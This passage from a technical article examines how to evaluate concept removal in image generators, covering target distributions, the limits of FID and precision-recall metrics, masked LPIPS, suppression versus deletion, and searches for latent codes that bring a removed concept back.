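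In the example above, a generator that dropped the faces perfectly would raise the number of men in 15,000 images by 15%, from 7,500 to 8,625. A generator that left this number unchanged would have missed its training target, so no generator can score perfectly on both measures.

Extrapolation raised the number of men, while repulsion changed it only slightly. This is good evidence that repulsion better preserves the original mix of faces. But part of the rise under extrapolation may be what dropping the original faces with bangs requires. To say how much, we would need to know how many of those faces were women. The small change under repulsion suggests that the generator mostly gives the same women different hair. Many users would prefer that, even though it isn't what the training objective specifies.

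George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, argue that researchers should define the target distribution before choosing a method. For text-to-image models, they propose

p_new(x | y) ∝ p_old(x | y) · exp(−βE(x))

where y is the prompt, E(x) measures how strongly image x shows the concept, and β sets how strictly to remove it. Images with E = 0 keep their relative proportions, so with a large β this amounts to dropping the unwanted images. The formula applies to each prompt separately, and the mix of prompts stays the same. If half the prompts ask for a woman, half the images still show women. A GAN has no prompt to hold gender fixed, so the same formula gives 42.5%.

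An engineer who wants to remove the faces but keep the sexes balanced could weight the positive samples. Counting each woman about 1.35 times (460/340) as much as each man would restore the 50% share.

### What FID can miss

FID responds very weakly to rare content. If a single feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in ordinary images, and the concept raises it by 3, then a generator that still draws the concept in 15% of its images has an FID of 0.42 from data without the concept. At 1.5%, the FID is 0.006. A tenfold drop in the concept's share reduces the FID almost seventyfold because, for rare content, both parts of the formula grow roughly with the square of the share.

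Even for common features, general differences in image quality can affect Ret-FID more than the presence of the concept does. When Tiwary and colleagues retrained only the last ten layers (CF-k), more than 80% of the bangs remained, and Ret-FID was 7.70. The exponential repulsion loss removed 90% of the bangs and had a Ret-FID of 7.94. By that measure, the two results were almost equally far from a generator retrained without bangs.

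The classifier network used to compute FID also affects how sensitive the score is to different changes. In *F?D*, Kabra and Balakrishnan (2023) generated pairs of faces that differed in roughly one attribute, then mixed them in different proportions and recomputed the distance. Hats changed the distance most, while frowns, wrinkles and chubby faces had little effect. In a separate test on real photographs, blurring the eyes barely changed FID. Removing glasses is most likely to damage the area around the eyes, so FID is poorly suited to checking that edit. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) similarly found that, for face images, FID is most sensitive to areas outside the face.

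Generators can rank differently when the features come from another network. Kabra and Balakrishnan found that StyleGAN2 beat three other face generators on most feature sets, but did worse than a diffusion model on features from a face-recognition network. For a generator edited to remove glasses, it would make sense to report the distance on both kinds of features.

A low FID doesn't guarantee variety either. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,000 real photographs with the full set of 1.2 million they came from. The FID was 4.13, which would normally indicate a very good generator, although the sample contained less than 1% of the photographs. This can happen because FID compares only the mean and covariance of the features. An edit can also make images less realistic or less varied, and FID combines both failures in one number.

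Precision and recall are meant to separate these failures. Both use a ball around each image in feature space that extends to one of the image's nearest neighbours. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside the balls around real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall inside the balls around generated ones. Vashist and colleagues found that the balls are often too large. When they added increasing noise to an encoded version of 5,000 photographs, precision stayed at 1.00 even as the pictures became visibly worse.

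One proposal is to measure the distances between generated and real images directly. One score averages the distance from each generated image to the nearest real one, and the other averages the distance from each real image to the nearest generated one. In the noise test, the first score rose from 31.38 to 34.96. Rare damage can still have little effect on an average, but every image has its own distance, so an engineer can sort the images by distance and look at the worst.

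Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested earlier pairs of measures on simple artificial data, including cases where the generator drops nine of ten clusters. They found that every measure failed many of the tests, and concluded that all existing measures of realism and variety are flawed. Their work predates the distances that Vashist and colleagues propose, but it is a good reason not to rely on any single score.

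### Comparing the same picture before and after

LPIPS compares two pictures made from the same latent code, so an engineer can avoid the problem of rare content by calculating it only for faces that had glasses. But over the whole picture, removing large sunglasses gives a higher LPIPS than removing thin frames, even if nothing else changes. A mask solves this by limiting the comparison to the area outside the intended edit. Wang and colleagues drew such masks by hand for their warped cats and horses and used them only for scoring.

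Deciding where the mask should end can be hard. *Edit-GRPO* (2026), a paper on image editing, uses a segmentation network to find the edited region in both the original and the edited picture. It excludes changes of style, text and tone, for which the network can't find a clear region. Making a face look younger would probably cause the same difficulty.

Some changes outside the mask are also correct. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) gives an example where removing a television also removed the pink light on the wall around it. Its measure widens the mask slightly before comparing the remaining pixels. For glasses, a wider mask would allow for the frames' shadow on the cheeks.

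Masked LPIPS is suitable when each latent code should still produce the same image apart from the concept. If the aim is instead to stop the generator from producing faces with bangs, a code that used to produce a woman with bangs may now produce a completely different person, and LPIPS would be high even though the removal had succeeded. In that case it makes more sense to apply LPIPS only to codes whose original images had no bangs.

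### Suppressing a concept or deleting it

If a generator stops drawing glasses for ordinary codes but still contains most of what it needs to draw them, the concept has been suppressed. Deletion would leave a generator that behaves as if it had never been trained on images of glasses.

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, measured the difference in diffusion models trained on pictures in 50 artistic styles. They generated images with an edited model and a retrained one and estimated how much more likely each image was under the model that made it. The sum of the two average differences in log-likelihood is close to zero if the models behave alike. These are the results for removing Monet's style:

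| Model compared with a retrained one | Share of images not classified as Monet | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained with another random seed | 100% | 0.27 |
| Original, before removal | 0% | 84.4 |
| Edited with ESD | 100% | 180.9 |
| Edited with EDiff | 99% | 334.7 |

The removal methods ESD and EDiff both nearly eliminated Van Gogh's style according to the classifier, but they left the model further from one retrained without the style than it had been before the edit. When asked for Van Gogh, the retrained models drew in a consistent but wrong style, while the edited models drew pictures with hardly any style, so someone could tell that Van Gogh had been removed.

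A similar problem occurs in classifiers. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) found in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* that existing methods lower the probability of the forgotten class but don't reproduce how a retrained classifier distributes probability over the remaining classes. The probabilities of the most similar classes can then reveal that the classifier was edited.

These results suggest that the concept was not deleted, but they don't show that suppression failed. ESD may be enough for a company that only wants to stop selling pictures in Monet's style. The distance from a retrained model matters much more to someone who asks a company to remove the influence of their photographs.

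GANs don't provide likelihoods, so this distance isn't directly available for them. But researchers can make a similar comparison between random seeds by separately retraining two generators without the concept and calculating the FID between them. This would show how low Ret-FID can realistically go. Tiwary and colleagues ran each method three times but didn't report this FID.

Tests can also overstate removal when they are too similar to the examples used for it. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) compared language models' scores on the removed texts with those on other texts containing related knowledge. Across 18 combinations of model, dataset and method, removal often looked less successful on the related texts. A similar test for a face generator would be to remove glasses using examples with clear lenses, then count how many generated faces still have sunglasses.

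### Codes that random sampling misses

Even a perfect count of random images measures only an average. Feng and colleagues distinguish the average risk of producing the target from the worst risk over all the kinds of input that the removal should cover. If h(x) is 1 when image x shows the concept and 0 otherwise, the average risk for a GAN is

R = E[h(G(z))]

over random latent codes z. Finding no glasses in 15,000 images is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.02%, or 200 in a million images. A larger sample would lower this limit, but it still couldn't show that no code gives glasses. Codes usually come from a normal distribution, which can produce any vector, though some only extremely rarely. Someone who has the weights can also enter any code they like.

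A deliberate search is a stronger test, as Moon and colleagues showed when their search brought back bangs. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) describes another kind of search, which starts from a real photograph of something the generator seems to omit and looks for the intermediate-layer activations that best reproduce the photograph. An engineer could run this search on photographs of people in glasses. If the best reconstruction lacks the glasses, that is good evidence of removal but not proof, because the search may have missed a better reconstruction.

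A successful reconstruction is also ambiguous, because face generators can reproduce people who weren't in their training data and may be able to reproduce unfamiliar glasses too, especially when the search can set thousands of activations freely. Running the same search on a generator retrained on images without glasses would give a baseline. If glasses are just as easy to reconstruct with that generator, the edit has worked as well as deleting the data would have.

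### A minimal set of tests

The following tests would cover most of these problems:

1. **State the target.** Say whether the edit should drop the unwanted images or change them, and calculate the expected share of each correlated feature.
2. **Have people check the count.** After the edit, look at every image the classifier flags and at 1,000 that it doesn't. If five of those 1,000 show glasses, a sample of 15,000 contains about 75 pairs that the classifier missed. At the speed of Moon and colleagues' volunteers, checking 1,000 images takes about ten minutes.
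3. **Score the controls in the same way.** Apply the same classifier and the same manual check to the original generator and, on benchmarks, to two generators retrained with different random seeds.
4. **Measure side effects separately.** Compare other features with their expected shares, use masked LPIPS on suitable codes, and report realism and variety as two scores.
5. **Search for the concept.** Look for codes that bring it back, both immediately after the edit and after a little further training, which can undo a removal.

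Only the tests that use retrained generators require the original training data. Someone who has downloaded a generator can run all the others, using images from the unedited generator as the reference for realism and variety.
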